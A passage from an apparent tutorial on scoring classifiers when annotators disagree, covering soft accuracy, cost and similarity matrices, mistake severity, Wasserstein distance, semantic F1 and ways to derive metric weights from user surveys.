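The same prediction can look much better on one scale than on the other. Kurniawan and colleagues give the example of annotators who split evenly between two labels and a system that predicts .2 and .8. Its soft accuracy is .7, while 1 minus the divergence is more than .9. A reader who sees only the second figure may think the system almost perfect, although 30% of its probability would have to move to the other label to match the annotators. A target such as "at least .9" therefore means different things for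 the two scores.

The gap between the scores also shows what kind of error a system makes. On the delivery comment, B has a soft accuracy of .8, and 1 minus its divergence is .95. A system that gave annoyance .5, anger .3, disappointment 0 and joy .2 would also have a soft accuracy of .8, but 1 minus its divergence would be only .80. B's errors are small and spread over all four labels, whereas this system moved disappointment's whole share to joy, which nobody chose.

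Kurniawan and colleagues also compared the scores on artificial data, using 500 random pairs of votes and predictions in each of several settings. Soft accuracy and Jensen–Shannon divergence were strongly correlated (.92 to .98). The correlation between soft accuracy and ordinary accuracy ranged from −.03 to .73, and entropy correlation was almost unrelated to every other score. Because the predictions were random, these results show that the scores measure different things, but not how often they would rank two real systems differently. Of the scores tested, soft accuracy agreed best with human preferences, though only modestly.

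### What the average can hide

A system can improve its average score on contested inputs without recognising which inputs are contested. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse (2026)*, a study of arguments that leave a premise unstated, warns that a system predicting close to .5 everywhere does well on contested inputs because the vote shares there are also close to .5.

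With three annotators and two labels, a contested comment has a vote share of 1/3 or 2/3. On every such comment, a system that always predicts .5 has a Manhattan distance of .33, while one that always predicts the majority answer with certainty has a distance of .67. On unanimous comments, the first system has a distance of 1 and the second has 0. About 34% of the comments in Bazaid and Zubiaga's collection were contested, so overall the first system would average .77 and the second .23. An evaluator who reported only the contested comments would therefore prefer the first system, even though it makes the same prediction for every comment.

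Bazaid and Zubiaga found a milder form of this effect in real classifiers. They trained two Arabic language models on majority labels and on vote shares, in four settings each. Training on vote shares lowered Manhattan distance on contested comments in seven of the eight cases and raised it on unanimous comments in six. The models' predictions had become less extreme in general. When they ranked comments by how close the prediction was to .5, the best model put a contested comment above a unanimous one 67% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and a simple word-count model scored 59–60%.

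Kohli found a similar problem with label smoothing, a cheap substitute for collecting many votes. Label smoothing trains a model on the majority label mixed with a little probability for every other label, so the training targets are equally uncertain for every input. In Kohli's test on sentence pairs with 100 annotators each, heavy smoothing had a lower KL divergence than training on the real vote shares for the most contested third of the pairs (.143 against .167). For the clearest third, its divergence was more than twice as high (.265 against .121). Entropy correlation was .45–.49 at all levels of smoothing and .64 for the real vote shares. Scoring contested and clear inputs separately, and reporting entropy correlation alongside KL divergence, reveals this uniform uncertainty.

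Calibration scores should also use vote shares as the reference instead of majority labels. Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and checks whether, for example, answers given with 60% confidence are right about 60% of the time. If "right" means matching the majority label, the score penalises a system that gives an answer .62 because 62% of people choose it, since that answer matches the majority label every time. In Kohli's test, the model trained on majority labels looked better calibrated than the one trained on vote shares (.036 against .098, where lower is better). When Kohli compared the predicted probabilities with the vote shares instead, the order reversed (.090 against .031).

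## Weighting errors by their distance from an acceptable answer

Soft accuracy and the Brier score don't account for how close labels are in meaning. Moving a tenth of the probability from annoyance to anger can worsen a system's score as much as moving it from annoyance to joy. A cost matrix is a table of penalties for every pair of labels, with 0 where the answer matches. A similarity matrix instead gives each pair a credit between 0 and 1.

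### The matrix for "bank"

Resnik and Yarowsky proposed such a matrix in their 1997 paper on word senses. Their example was "bank", with six senses in three groups:

| | Institution | Building | Supply | Shoreline | Ridge | Row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial institution | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Bank building | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| General supply or reserve | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
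| Shoreline | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Ridge or embankment | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Row or array | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

If a sentence is about a financial institution, a program gets a penalty of 1 for answering "building" and 4 for answering "shoreline", whereas accuracy counts each as one error.

The delivery comment needs a smaller matrix:

| Distance | Annoyance | Anger | Disappointment | Joy |
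|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annoyance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Anger | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Disappointment | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Joy | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The similarity between two labels is 1 minus the ratio of their distance to the largest distance. Against the reference label, "annoyance", system A's answer scores 1, system B's "anger" scores 1 − 1/4 = .75, and system C's "joy" scores 0.

Resnik and Yarowsky describe two ways to use the matrix. The simpler one averages the distance between the answer and the correct label over all inputs. The other multiplies the probability the system gives each label by that label's distance from the correct one and adds up the products. For the delivery comment, this gives .1 × 1 = .1 for A and .45 × 1 + .1 × 2 + .05 × 4 = .85 for B. The two methods give the same score when a system puts all its probability on one label.

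The probability-weighted distance is not a proper scoring rule. If the true shares of annoyance, anger and disappointment are .5, .3 and .2, a system that reports them exactly has an expected distance of .94, while a system that assigns all its probability to annoyance has an expected distance of .3 × 1 + .2 × 2 = .7.

The same calculation extends the matrix to votes. The average distance from the ten annotators' choices is .7 for "annoyance", .9 for "anger", 1.6 for "disappointment" and 4 for "joy", which gives credits of .83, .78, .6 and 0. "Anger" loses little credit because the annotators who did not choose it mostly chose something close to it.

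### Turning distances into credits

How an evaluator converts distance to credit can decide which system wins. Suppose one system makes two errors of distance 1 and another makes a single error of distance 2. With the formula above, both lose .5 in total. If the evaluator squares the similarities, the first system loses .88 and the second .75. If the evaluator squares the distances instead, the first loses .13 and the second .25.

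Another common formula is 1/(1 + βd), where d is the distance and β sets how fast the credit falls. The credit never reaches 0, so with β = 1 the answer "joy", at a distance of 4, would still get .2 for a complaint.

A matrix that gives generous partial credit also raises the score of random guessing. A random choice among the four emotions scores .56 on average when the reference label is annoyance, compared with .25 under accuracy. Evaluators should publish the random-guessing score alongside the other scores, or readers may mistake .6 for a good result.

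### Where the numbers come from

Many label sets are already organised as a tree. Biologists group species into families, and WordNet, a dictionary database, groups nouns by meaning. The distance between two labels is the number of steps between them, or the height at which their branches meet. These distances are easy to explain, and nobody can tune them to favour a system, but using them means treating every step as equally important. Resnik and Yarowsky suggested averaging the distances from several dictionaries, which makes the result depend less on one editor's arrangement.

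Word embeddings can supply distances without a tree. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, learned from large amounts of text so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. *Beyond One-Hot-Encoding* (Perotti, Bertolotto and colleagues, 2023) derived similarities from both a tree and embeddings for a collection of pictures with 100 labels, and used them to train classifiers. The tree places "sea" far from all animals, while the embeddings place it among crab, dolphin, shark, trout and whale. If used for scoring, the embedding similarities would give partial credit to a classifier that mistakes an empty sea for a shark.

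*Semantic F1 Scores*, by Chochlakis and colleagues, covers partial credit for sets of labels and gives a more serious example. "Doctor" and "patient" have similar embeddings because they often occur in the same texts, but a medical classifier that confuses them has made a bad mistake.

Correlations between labels in annotated data have a similar weakness. Annoyance and disappointment may correlate because customers often feel both, but that doesn't make one a fair substitute for the other. Chochlakis and colleagues used correlations among 27 emotions and warn that the results may not carry over to other settings. They also advise computing the correlations on data outside the test set. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and the usual conversion to a 0–1 scale gives two uncorrelated labels a credit of .5.

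Similarities taken from a psychological model do not depend on a particular collection of texts. The psychologist Robert Plutchik arranged emotions in a wheel, with similar emotions side by side and opposites across from each other. Chochlakis and colleagues set the similarity of two emotions to .5 + cos(θ)/2, where θ is the angle between them. Neighbours score nearly 1, emotions at a right angle .5, and opposites 0. They caution that one wheel may not fit everyone, since cultures differ in which moral concepts they see as related. Evaluators can also ask people to rate the similarity of labels, though annotators in *SHOE* (2026) agreed much less on the middle of the scale than on its extremes.

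The penalty for an error can also depend on the task. A program that reads text aloud has to distinguish the fish "bass" from the musical term because they are pronounced differently, but confusing two senses with the same pronunciation doesn't affect the speech. For this task, Resnik and Yarowsky suggested penalising only the errors that change the pronunciation. For machine translation, they suggested penalising only confusions between senses that the target language expresses with different words.

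### Fixed credits for musical keys

Researchers who build programs to detect the key of a piece of music have used a hand-set similarity rule for about two decades. A key consists of a home note and a mode, major or minor. mir_eval, a software library for scoring music analysis, lists the credits:

| Relation to the reference key | Answer if the reference is C major | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Same key | C major | 1 |
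| A perfect fifth away, same mode | G major | .5 |
| Relative major or minor | A minor | .3 |
| Parallel major or minor | C minor | .2 |
| Any other | for example, B major | 0 |

The rule comes from MIREX, a recurring competition for music-analysis programs. *End-to-End Musical Key Estimation Using a Convolutional Neural Network* (2017) justifies partial credit on the grounds that A minor and C major contain the same notes and differ only in the home note. This doesn't explain the amounts of credit, because G major earns more than A minor even though it shares only six of its seven notes with C major.

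Nobody seems to have documented why the credits have these values. In a GitHub discussion, *perfect 5th detection in mir_eval.key is asymmetric*, an organiser of the MIREX key-detection task suspected that participants in the 2005 competition had agreed on them. The organiser objected to "too many magic numbers in there" and kept the score only for comparison with earlier years, preferring to list each type of error separately. A single total can hide large differences. A system that is exactly right on 60% of pieces and unrelated on the rest scores 60, the same as one that is exactly right on 40%, a fifth away on another 40% and unrelated on the rest.

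A user noticed that mir_eval gave .5 for answering G major when the reference was C major, but 0 for the reverse. MIREX has given credit in both directions since 2017, and mir_eval now offers that rule as an option. Another user had spent days looking for a bug before finding that this difference was the cause. Anyone who publishes a score with hand-set credits should publish the full table of credits and state which label is the reference and which is the answer.

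*Deployment-constrained key estimation with a DSP-guided transformer reranker* (2026) still uses these credits, applying them to 1,000 pieces of music. It also tests separately whether systems differ in exact matches, which shows whether a lead depends on partial credit. Random guessing among the 24 keys earns about .10 on average, compared with .56 for the four emotions.

### Mistake severity and its flaw

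In a tree of labels, the lowest common ancestor of two labels is the point where their branches first meet. Its height is the number of steps down to the furthest label below it. Suppose annoyance and anger meet at "hostile feelings", those two meet disappointment at "negative feelings", and joy meets the rest at the top. The common ancestor's height is then 1 for annoyance and anger, 2 for either of them and disappointment, and 3 for joy and any other label. The running example's matrix uses 4 for joy instead of 3 because a thank-you note in reply to a complaint would be especially bad.

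The organisers of the ImageNet competition once reported an error based on these heights, but dropped it because it ranked the competitors in the same order as ordinary error rates. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) revived the idea in *Making Better Mistakes*. They defined the severity of a mistake as the height of the lowest common ancestor of the answer and the reference label, and averaged it over the inputs a classifier got wrong. They found that image classifiers were making far fewer mistakes than in earlier years, but the average severity of those mistakes had stayed about the same.

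Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, found a flaw in this average. Suppose one model makes 10 errors of severity 6 on 100 inputs, and another makes the same 10 errors plus 10 more of severity 2. The first has a mistake severity of 6 and the second (60 + 20)/20 = 4, so the second scores better although it is strictly worse. Any extra error that is milder than the model's current average lowers that average. Perotti and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a model that makes a mild error on every picture beats one whose only error is mistaking a maple for a rocket.

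Averaging over all inputs, with a distance of 0 for each correct answer, fixes this. The two models then score 60/100 = .6 and 80/100 = .8, which ranks them correctly.

Bertinetto and colleagues' own results show the difference between the two averages. They trained classifiers on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 1,010 species, and reported both figures. Lower is better in every column:

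| Training method | Error rate | Mistake severity | Mean distance over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.0% | 2.43 | 1.07 |
| Places related species close together | 60.1% | 2.11 | 1.27 |
| Some probability for related species | 44.0% | 2.35 | 1.03 |
| More probability for related species | 55.5% | 2.10 | 1.16 |

Standard training ranks last on mistake severity, but when distance is averaged over all inputs, it beats both of the methods with high error rates. Only the third method improves on standard training on both measures without making more errors. Karthik and colleagues plotted how often each kind of mistake occurred and found that some specialised methods made about as many severe mistakes as standard training and many more mild ones.

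The mean distance over all inputs equals the error rate multiplied by the mistake severity (.44 × 2.43 = 1.07), so it combines how often a system fails with how badly. Bertinetto and colleagues found that it rose almost linearly with the error rate, so it seldom ranks systems differently than the error rate does. It is sensible to report all three measures, as Garg, Sani and Anand (2022) do in *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity*.

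Another option is to report the error rate at each level of the tree. If a system calls a maple an oak, Perotti and colleagues count an error among the 100 labels, but a correct answer at the level where both belong to the group "trees". A classifier they trained on similarities from the tree had about the same error rate among the 100 labels as one trained the standard way (22.7% against 22.5%). At the level where the 100 labels form four groups, its error rate was 3.6%, against 4.5% for standard training. Users may find these figures easier to understand than an average height.

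### Choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost

If a system is given the penalty matrix, it can use its probabilities to pick the answer with the lowest expected penalty. Suppose it gives joy .4, annoyance .25, anger .2 and disappointment .15. Joy is the most probable label, but the other three have a combined probability of .6, and answering "joy" when any of them is correct has a penalty of 4, so the expected penalty is .6 × 4 = 2.4. Answering "annoyance" has a lower expected penalty of .4 × 4 + .2 × 1 + .15 × 2 = 2.1.

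Karthik and colleagues applied this old rule to image classifiers without retraining them. They proved that when the distances come from a tree, the rule never changes an answer whose probability is above .5. Modern classifiers are usually that confident, so the rule had little effect on accuracy. It mainly improved the order of the lower-ranked labels.

They then repeated the test with the labels shuffled at random among the ends of the tree, so that the distances had no meaning. The rule still gave the top-ranked labels a much lower average distance than earlier methods did. A good distance-based score is therefore no evidence that the distance matrix is right.

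### Moving probability between labels

Wasserstein distance, also known as earth mover's distance, extends the matrix to the whole judgement distribution. Imagine the system's probabilities as piles of earth that someone has to rearrange until they match the vote shares. Moving a share of probability from one label to another costs that share multiplied by the distance between them. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

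W = min Σ γᵢⱼ × d(i, j)

where γᵢⱼ is the share moved from label i to label j, and the plan must turn the predictions into the vote shares exactly. *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models* (2025) gives the formula in this general form, which works with any distance matrix.

For the delivery comment, the votes are .5 for annoyance, .3 for anger and .2 for disappointment. System A puts .9 on annoyance and .1 on anger. Matching the votes requires moving .2 from annoyance to anger, which adds .2 to the Wasserstein distance, and .2 from annoyance to disappointment, which adds .4. The total distance is .6.

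System B puts .15 too much on anger and .05 too much on joy. The smallest possible total is .4, reached by moving .1 from anger to annoyance (which adds .1), .05 from anger to disappointment (.1) and .05 from joy to disappointment (.2). Half of that total comes from the 5% that B gave to joy.

| | A | B | C | .25 for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft accuracy (higher is better) | .6 | .8 | 0 | .7 |
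| Wasserstein distance (lower is better) | .6 | .4 | 4 | 1.1 |

The system that gives each emotion a probability of .25 scores better than A on soft accuracy but worse on Wasserstein distance, because some of its probability goes to joy, while A's errors are all among the negative emotions.

If every pair of different labels has a distance of 1, the Wasserstein distance is the share of probability that has to move. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) calls this special case total variation distance. It equals half the Manhattan distance, or 1 minus soft accuracy. For a question with only two labels, Wasserstein distance is therefore a multiple of Manhattan distance and, like Manhattan distance, favours predictions that leave out minority readings when there are few annotators.

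For ordered labels, such as ratings from 1 to 5, the calculation is shorter. The evaluator computes running totals of the shares, from the lowest rating to the highest, for both the predictions and the votes, then sums the absolute differences between the two sets of totals. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well language models judge the urgency of medical cases, uses this method on four levels. If all the clinicians choose the lowest level, a model that always answers the second level has a distance of 1, and one that always answers the highest has a distance of 3. Jensen–Shannon divergence would be the same for both models.

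The shortcut assumes equal steps between ratings. In the sarcasm and paraphrase tasks of the 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition, Leonardelli and colleagues defined the cost of moving probability as the difference between two positions on the scale. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the answers to a survey question may be clearly ordered but not equally far apart. For example, the step from "agree" to "neutral" may mean more than the step from "strongly agree" to "agree". The paper combines Wasserstein distance with Jensen–Shannon distance in equal parts, which halves the influence of the equal-step assumption but does not test it.

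### The middle answer that nobody chose

On a rating scale, many evaluators square the distance, so an error of two steps counts four times as much as an error of one. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023) describes this as customary in grading disease severity, where researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa. This measures agreement between two sets of ratings, using squared penalties and correcting for chance. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) uses the same measure to compare a model's marks with teachers' marks, because it gives partial credit for nearby grades.

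Squared distance is suitable when one rating is right and the annotators' errors scatter around it, but it misleads when the annotators are divided. Suppose half of them rate a comment 1 and the other half rate it 5. An answer of 3 is two steps from every rating, so its squared distance is 4. An answer of 1 has a squared distance of 0 for half the annotators and 16 for the others, which averages 8, so 3 gets the better score even though no annotator chose it.

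Unsquared distance doesn't solve the problem, since 1, 3 and 5 all have an average distance of 2. The evaluator needs a score that can reward a system for predicting the split:

| Prediction | Mean distance | Mean squared distance | Ranked probability score | Wasserstein distance to the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for certain | 2 | 8 | .5 | 2 |
| 3 for certain | 2 | 4 | .5 | 2 |
| Half on 1, half on 5 | 2 | 8 | .25 | 0 |

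The ranked probability score compares running totals as Wasserstein distance does, but it squares the differences before adding them up, then divides the sum by the number of steps on the scale. It is a proper scoring rule and can compare the predictions with one annotator's rating at a time, as in the table. Lower is better in every column, and the accurate prediction scores better only in the last two.

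Real test sets contain such splits. In the paraphrase task, four annotators judged on a scale from −5 to 5 whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" mean the same. They answered −3, −1, 4 and 5. The average squared distance from these ratings is 11.25 for an answer of 1 and 16.25 for −1, the best of the ratings the annotators gave. Squared distance therefore favours 1, which would suggest that the two questions are slightly similar, although the annotators were divided between "different" and "nearly the same".

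### Partial credit for sets of labels

If a system should name every emotion that applies, a matrix of distances between single labels is not enough, because the evaluator also has to decide which predicted label to compare with which correct one. Semantic F1, the score that Chochlakis and colleagues proposed in 2025, compares the sets in both directions. Let P be the predicted set, T the correct set and S the similarity matrix:

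- semantic precision = the average, over the labels in P, of each label's similarity to its closest match in T
- semantic recall = the average, over the labels in T, of each label's similarity to its closest match in P
- semantic F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that a system answers {anger} and the correct set is {annoyance, disappointment}. The closest match for anger is annoyance, so precision is .75. For recall, annoyance has a similarity of .75 to anger and disappointment has .5, which averages .625. Semantic F1 is 2 × .75 × .625 / 1.375 = .68. Ordinary F1 would be 0. The table shows more answers for the same correct set:

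| Output | Semantic precision | Semantic recall | Semantic F1 | Ordinary F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| annoyance, disappointment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| annoyance, anger, disappointment | .92 | 1 | .96 | .8 |
| annoyance | 1 | .75 | .86 | .67 |
| all four emotions | .69 | 1 | .81 | .67 |
| anger | .75 | .63 | .68 | 0 |
| annoyance, joy | .5 | .75 | .6 | .5 |
| joy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both sets have one label, semantic F1 equals the similarity of the two labels. If the matrix gives no partial credit, semantic F1 equals ordinary F1. Adding "anger" to a perfect answer lowers the score by only .04, so a system can list several related emotions at little risk. Squaring or cubing the similarities increases the penalty.

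In some of their tests, Chochlakis and colleagues used precision or recall alone to show why both are needed. Precision alone did not penalise a system for missing correct labels, and recall alone did not penalise it for extra predictions. They also tried an older method that pairs each predicted label with a different correct one, extended so that leftover labels could match their nearest neighbour. A system could raise that score by adding more predictions close to one correct label while missing another.

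For trees of labels, an evaluator can instead compare the sets of labels at each level. *A Hierarchical Evaluation Metric for Document Classification*, a post from the University of Edinburgh, describes a method for hospital records that each have several diagnosis codes. Two codes for the same kind of heart attack share a parent in the tree, so a system that confuses them gets credit at the parent's level. The method counts the codes from each family. If a record has y codes from a family and the system predicts x, there are min(x, y) true positives, max(x − y, 0) false positives and max(y − x, 0) false negatives. Predicting two kinds of high blood pressure for a patient who has one therefore adds a false positive, which would be missed by checking only whether the family is present.

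### How well semantic F1 holds up

Chochlakis and colleagues first tested Semantic F1 on artificial data. They placed 24 labels on a circle, drew correct sets of one to four labels, and replaced some labels with others a fixed number of places away. Near misses were one to four places away and far misses five to eight. Each setting had 1,000 examples. Semantic F1 fell steadily as the replacements became more frequent or more distant. Ordinary F1 hardly changed with distance, and sometimes rose as the errors got worse.

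This result is almost guaranteed, because the same circle defined both the errors and the credits. A label four places away earns .75 by their formula, and one eight places away earns .25. In a more useful test, they mixed random noise into the true matrix to see what happens when the matrix is wrong. Semantic F1 still separated near misses from far ones under moderate noise, but when 80% of the matrix was noise, it did so only about as well as ordinary F1. Its advantage disappeared when they shuffled the rows of the matrix.

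In an experiment by Chochlakis and colleagues, a plausible but wrong similarity matrix did more harm than random noise. They put 48 labels on two separate circles, representing two groups of concepts that a system should not confuse. For the wrong matrix, they computed similarities from straight-line distances, with the circles only .2 apart. Their formula gives the label directly across on the wrong circle 1/1.2 = .83, more than the .79 it gives the next label on the correct circle. Semantic F1 did not reflect how often a system jumped to the wrong circle when it used this matrix, but it fell in proportion to those jumps when it used the correct one.

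They also tested whether the scores were linked to real outcomes, using recorded conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate part of their earnings to charity. Six language models labelled the emotions in each turn, and a simple statistical model used those labels to predict whether the listener gave more than the persuader. The researchers then checked whether the language models that scored best on a separate emotion test also gave the most useful labels for predicting donations. With a set of 11 emotions, the models' ranking by macro semantic F1 almost exactly matched their ranking by usefulness (p < .01), while ordinary macro F1 did not correlate with usefulness. In all the other settings, semantic F1 predicted usefulness at least as well as ordinary F1.

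This is some of the better evidence for partial credit, because a donation does not depend on anyone's opinion about which emotions are similar. But it comes from only six models, and the near-perfect ranking is the strongest of several comparisons. In a further test, Chochlakis and colleagues compared the models' scores on subjective tasks with their performance on tasks that have definite answers. The correlation was .83 for macro semantic F1 and .77 for ordinary macro F1, but when F1 was averaged over inputs, ordinary F1 had the higher correlation (.66 against .49 for semantic F1).

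They also used semantic F1 to decide when to stop training a classifier. This gave better test results than stopping by ordinary F1 in 13 of 21 comparisons and worse results in 8, but only 3 of these differences were statistically significant.

### Similar labels with different consequences

Confusing two labels with similar meanings can still have serious effects. The diagnosis codes for malignant and benign high blood pressure have the same parent in the tree of hospital codes, so a tree-based score treats a confusion between them as a mild error. But a doctor who acts on the wrong code may leave a dangerous condition untreated. Codes for the first and a later episode of care after the same heart attack are equally close in the tree, but confusing them mainly affects the paperwork.

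Distances based on trees, embeddings or correlations are the same in both directions, but mistaking one label for another is often worse than the reverse. If a company's manager phones every angry customer, labelling an annoyed customer as angry leads to one unnecessary call, while labelling an angry customer as merely annoyed may lose the company that customer. The cost matrix should then give the second error a higher penalty. If the company instead sends annoyed and angry customers the same apology, both penalties should be 0.

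## Taking the weights from users

Someone picked the distance of 4 between joy and a complaint, the .5 for a musical key a fifth away, and the .65 or .8 for a correct pair of labels. An evaluator can instead get such numbers from the people who have to deal with the errors.

Developers can be wrong about which errors matter. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, built an assistant that highlights meeting requests in emails and offers a shortcut for adding them to a calendar. They tested two versions, each of which classified 10 of 20 emails correctly. One highlighted 8 emails wrongly and missed 2 requests, while the other highlighted 2 wrongly and missed 8. The 158 people who used the version with few misses rated its accuracy about 13 percentage points higher than the other 167 rated theirs, and they were also more willing to use it. The researchers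 had expected people to prefer the version with few false alarms. People probably preferred fewer misses because they could ignore a wrong highlight but had to enter a missed meeting by hand.

Getting a weight from users takes five steps. For the delivery company whose manager phones every angry customer, they are:

1. Describe the application and what happens after each answer. ("When the system labels a comment as anger, a manager phones the customer.")
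2. Write scenarios that differ only in their errors, and give the errors as counts. ("Last month, 10 customers were angry. The system found 8 of them. It also flagged 4 customers who were only annoyed.")
3. Ask people to rate each scenario or to choose between two.
4. Find the weight that best reproduces their answers.
5. Use that weight to predict answers that played no part in step 4.

### An alarm that texts and an alarm that calls the police

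Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015), in *How Good is 85%?*, designed a survey of this type to find out how much people care about precision compared with recall. One application in the survey was a monitor that records which household appliances someone uses. In a typical scenario, the participant used the clothes dryer 10 times in three months. The monitor recognised 8 of those uses, mistook the other 2 for a different appliance, and twice reported the dryer when something else was running. Recall and precision are both 8/10.

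Each application had 16 scenarios, which combined four levels of recall with four levels of precision, from .5 to 1. After each one, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the accuracy would be acceptable, whether the system would be useful and whether they would start using it. Of the 50 participants, 26 judged an app that locates colleagues in an office, the appliance monitor, and a home alarm that texts the owner when a stranger enters. The other 24 judged the same alarm and a version that calls the police.

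Kay and colleagues then looked for the average of precision P and recall R that best predicted whether a person would call the accuracy acceptable. They compared three averages:

- harmonic: 1 / (α/P + (1 − α)/R)
- geometric: P^α × R^(1 − α)
- arithmetic: αP + (1 − α)R

The weight α sets how much precision matters relative to recall. At 0 only recall counts, at 1 only precision counts, and at .5 they count equally. The weighted harmonic mean of the two with α = .5 is F1.

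The geometric average fitted best, with a probability of .81, compared with .17 for the harmonic average, which is F1. The two differ most when precision and recall are far apart. A system with a precision of 1 and a recall of .5 scores .67 on F1 and .71 on the geometric average. People therefore seem to have penalized lopsided systems slightly less than F1 does, though the evidence for this is only moderate.

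The fitted weights differed more clearly:

| Application | Group | α |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm that sends a text | 26 people | .30 |
| Appliance monitor | 26 people | .49 |
| Office locator | 26 people | .49 |
| Alarm that sends a text | 24 people | .42 |
| Alarm that calls the police | 24 people | .53 |

People put up with false alarms to catch more intruders if the result was a text message, but not if it was a visit from the police. The detector is the same in both cases. The difference can decide which detector to install:

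| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Score for texts (α = .42) | Score for police calls (α = .53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | .9 | .6 | .72 | .71 | .74 |
| Eager | .6 | .9 | .72 | .76 | .73 |

F1 does not distinguish between the two detectors. The fitted scores are higher for the eager detector on texts and slightly higher for the cautious one on police calls.

The values of α are less certain than they look. For the same texting alarm, α was .30 in one group and .42 in another, a gap as large as the one between texting and calling the police. Kay and colleagues combined the groups to get .36. The difference between texting and calling the police is more reliable than either value alone, because the same people judged both versions.

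### Counting errors without looking at them

The weight α measures how much a false alarm matters compared with a miss, not how plausible an error is. In the appliance scenarios, the monitor confuses the dryer with "a different appliance", and the score is the same whether that appliance is the washing machine or the toaster.

People notice whether a mistake is plausible. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants gave an average rating of 95.0 to a system that missed nobody, 66.2 to one with plausible misses and 53.9 to one with implausible misses. An evaluator can account for this by stating in each survey scenario what the system confused. For the delivery company, the manager could mistakenly phone annoyed customers in half of the scenarios and happy customers in the other half. The difference in ratings shows how much partial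 credit "anger" should earn when the customer is only annoyed.

### From imaginary ratings to real ones

Kay and colleagues next tested whether answers about imaginary systems predict opinions of real ones. They asked 22 people to rate the rain forecasts of the weather apps and websites those people used, and had a year of records on how accurate those forecasts were in Seattle. Each person also rated eight imaginary scenarios for one of these services, all set in a month with 15 rainy days.

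The researchers predicted each participant's real rating from that person's imaginary ratings, after using everyone else's answers to learn how the two kinds of rating differ. The predictions were off by an average of .93 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 1.09 points for guessing the median rating every time. The gain was small partly because people rated most of the real forecasts as acceptable, which left little to predict.

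In the same comparison, people rated the forecasts they used higher than imaginary ones of the same accuracy, and their real ratings varied only about 60% as much. A survey about an imaginary system can therefore suggest how to weigh misses against false alarms, but a developer needs ratings of at least one system in use to learn how accurate the system has to be before people will accept it. Kay and colleagues believe that a score with a fitted weight will follow real acceptance more closely than F1 does, but the weather study did not compare the two.

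For repeat surveys, they recommend 20 to 25 people per application, with at most eight scenarios per person and at most two applications at a time. Eleven of the 26 people who had three applications to judge did not finish.

### Choosing between two results

Instead of rating scenarios one by one, people can compare them in pairs. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, tried this with ten people and the task of diagnosing cancer. Each screen showed the results of two classifiers for 100 patients, and the participant clicked on the preferred one. The aim was to find the weight a in the score

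a × TN + (1 − a) × TP

where TP is the share of patients whose cancer the classifier finds and TN the share of patients whom it correctly clears.

The search is short because each value of a corresponds to one cut-off. For a patient whose probability of cancer is p, answering "cancer" has an expected credit of (1 − a)p, and answering "no cancer" has an expected credit of a(1 − p). Answering "cancer" earns at least as much exactly when p is at least a, so a person's weight is the cut-off whose results the person likes best. In each round, the person makes four comparisons between cut-offs spread over the remaining range, and the program keeps the half that fits the answers. Five rounds, or at most 20 comparisons, narrow the range from 1 to about .03.

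The ten weights ran from .031 to .359. The person with the lowest weight considered finding one more cancer worth about 31 wrong alarms (.969/.031), while the person with the highest considered it worth fewer than two. Six of the ten settled on six or seven wrong alarms.

Ali and colleagues then showed each participant 15 new pairs, chosen at random. The fitted weight agreed with the person's choice in 73% of the pairs for one participant and in at least 87% for the other nine. They had no baseline, so it is unclear how often a reasonable guess at the weight would have agreed. The interviews support the method better, because all ten participants could say which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse.

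### How many labels are too many

Scoring a system that may answer with several labels requires a number for how much a longer answer is worth. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten, 2026) proposes a way to ask users for this number. It uses Tran and colleagues' formula, in which a correct pair is worth (1 + θ)/4 of a correct single label, where θ is the name used here for a setting between 1 and 3.

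The user compares two systems, one that always gives a single label and one that sometimes gives more. Suppose the first is right on 80% of the inputs, while the second gives the right label alone on 65% and a pair that includes it on another 20%. The second system has 15 points fewer exact answers and 20 points more correct pairs, so the two are equally good for a user who thinks a correct pair is worth .15/.20 = .75 of an exact answer, which means θ = 2. A user who prefers the second system has a θ above 2, and one who prefers the first has a θ below 2. Each new question tests the midpoint of the remaining range, so each answer halves it.

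Lopes de Souza and colleagues describe two ways to present the question. An evaluator can give the percentages, as above, but people who don't work with classifiers may find them hard to compare, and real data may not contain a sample with exactly those proportions. The researchers therefore prefer to show real inputs, each with its correct label and both systems' answers. A program draws test inputs at random and keeps an input only if it brings the sample closer to the break-even point that the question needs.

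They tested the second version on six data sets with a simulated user whose θ was 1.4, which corresponds to .6 for a correct pair. The procedure found that value on all six. Each question used 4 to 12 inputs, which they consider manageable, but the five questions they report used 32 to 42 inputs in total per data set.

So far only a simulated user has answered these questions, and it never made a mistake. One careless answer from a real person would discard the half of the range that contains the right value, and no later question could bring it back. Repeating an early question at the end would be an easy way to detect such a mistake.

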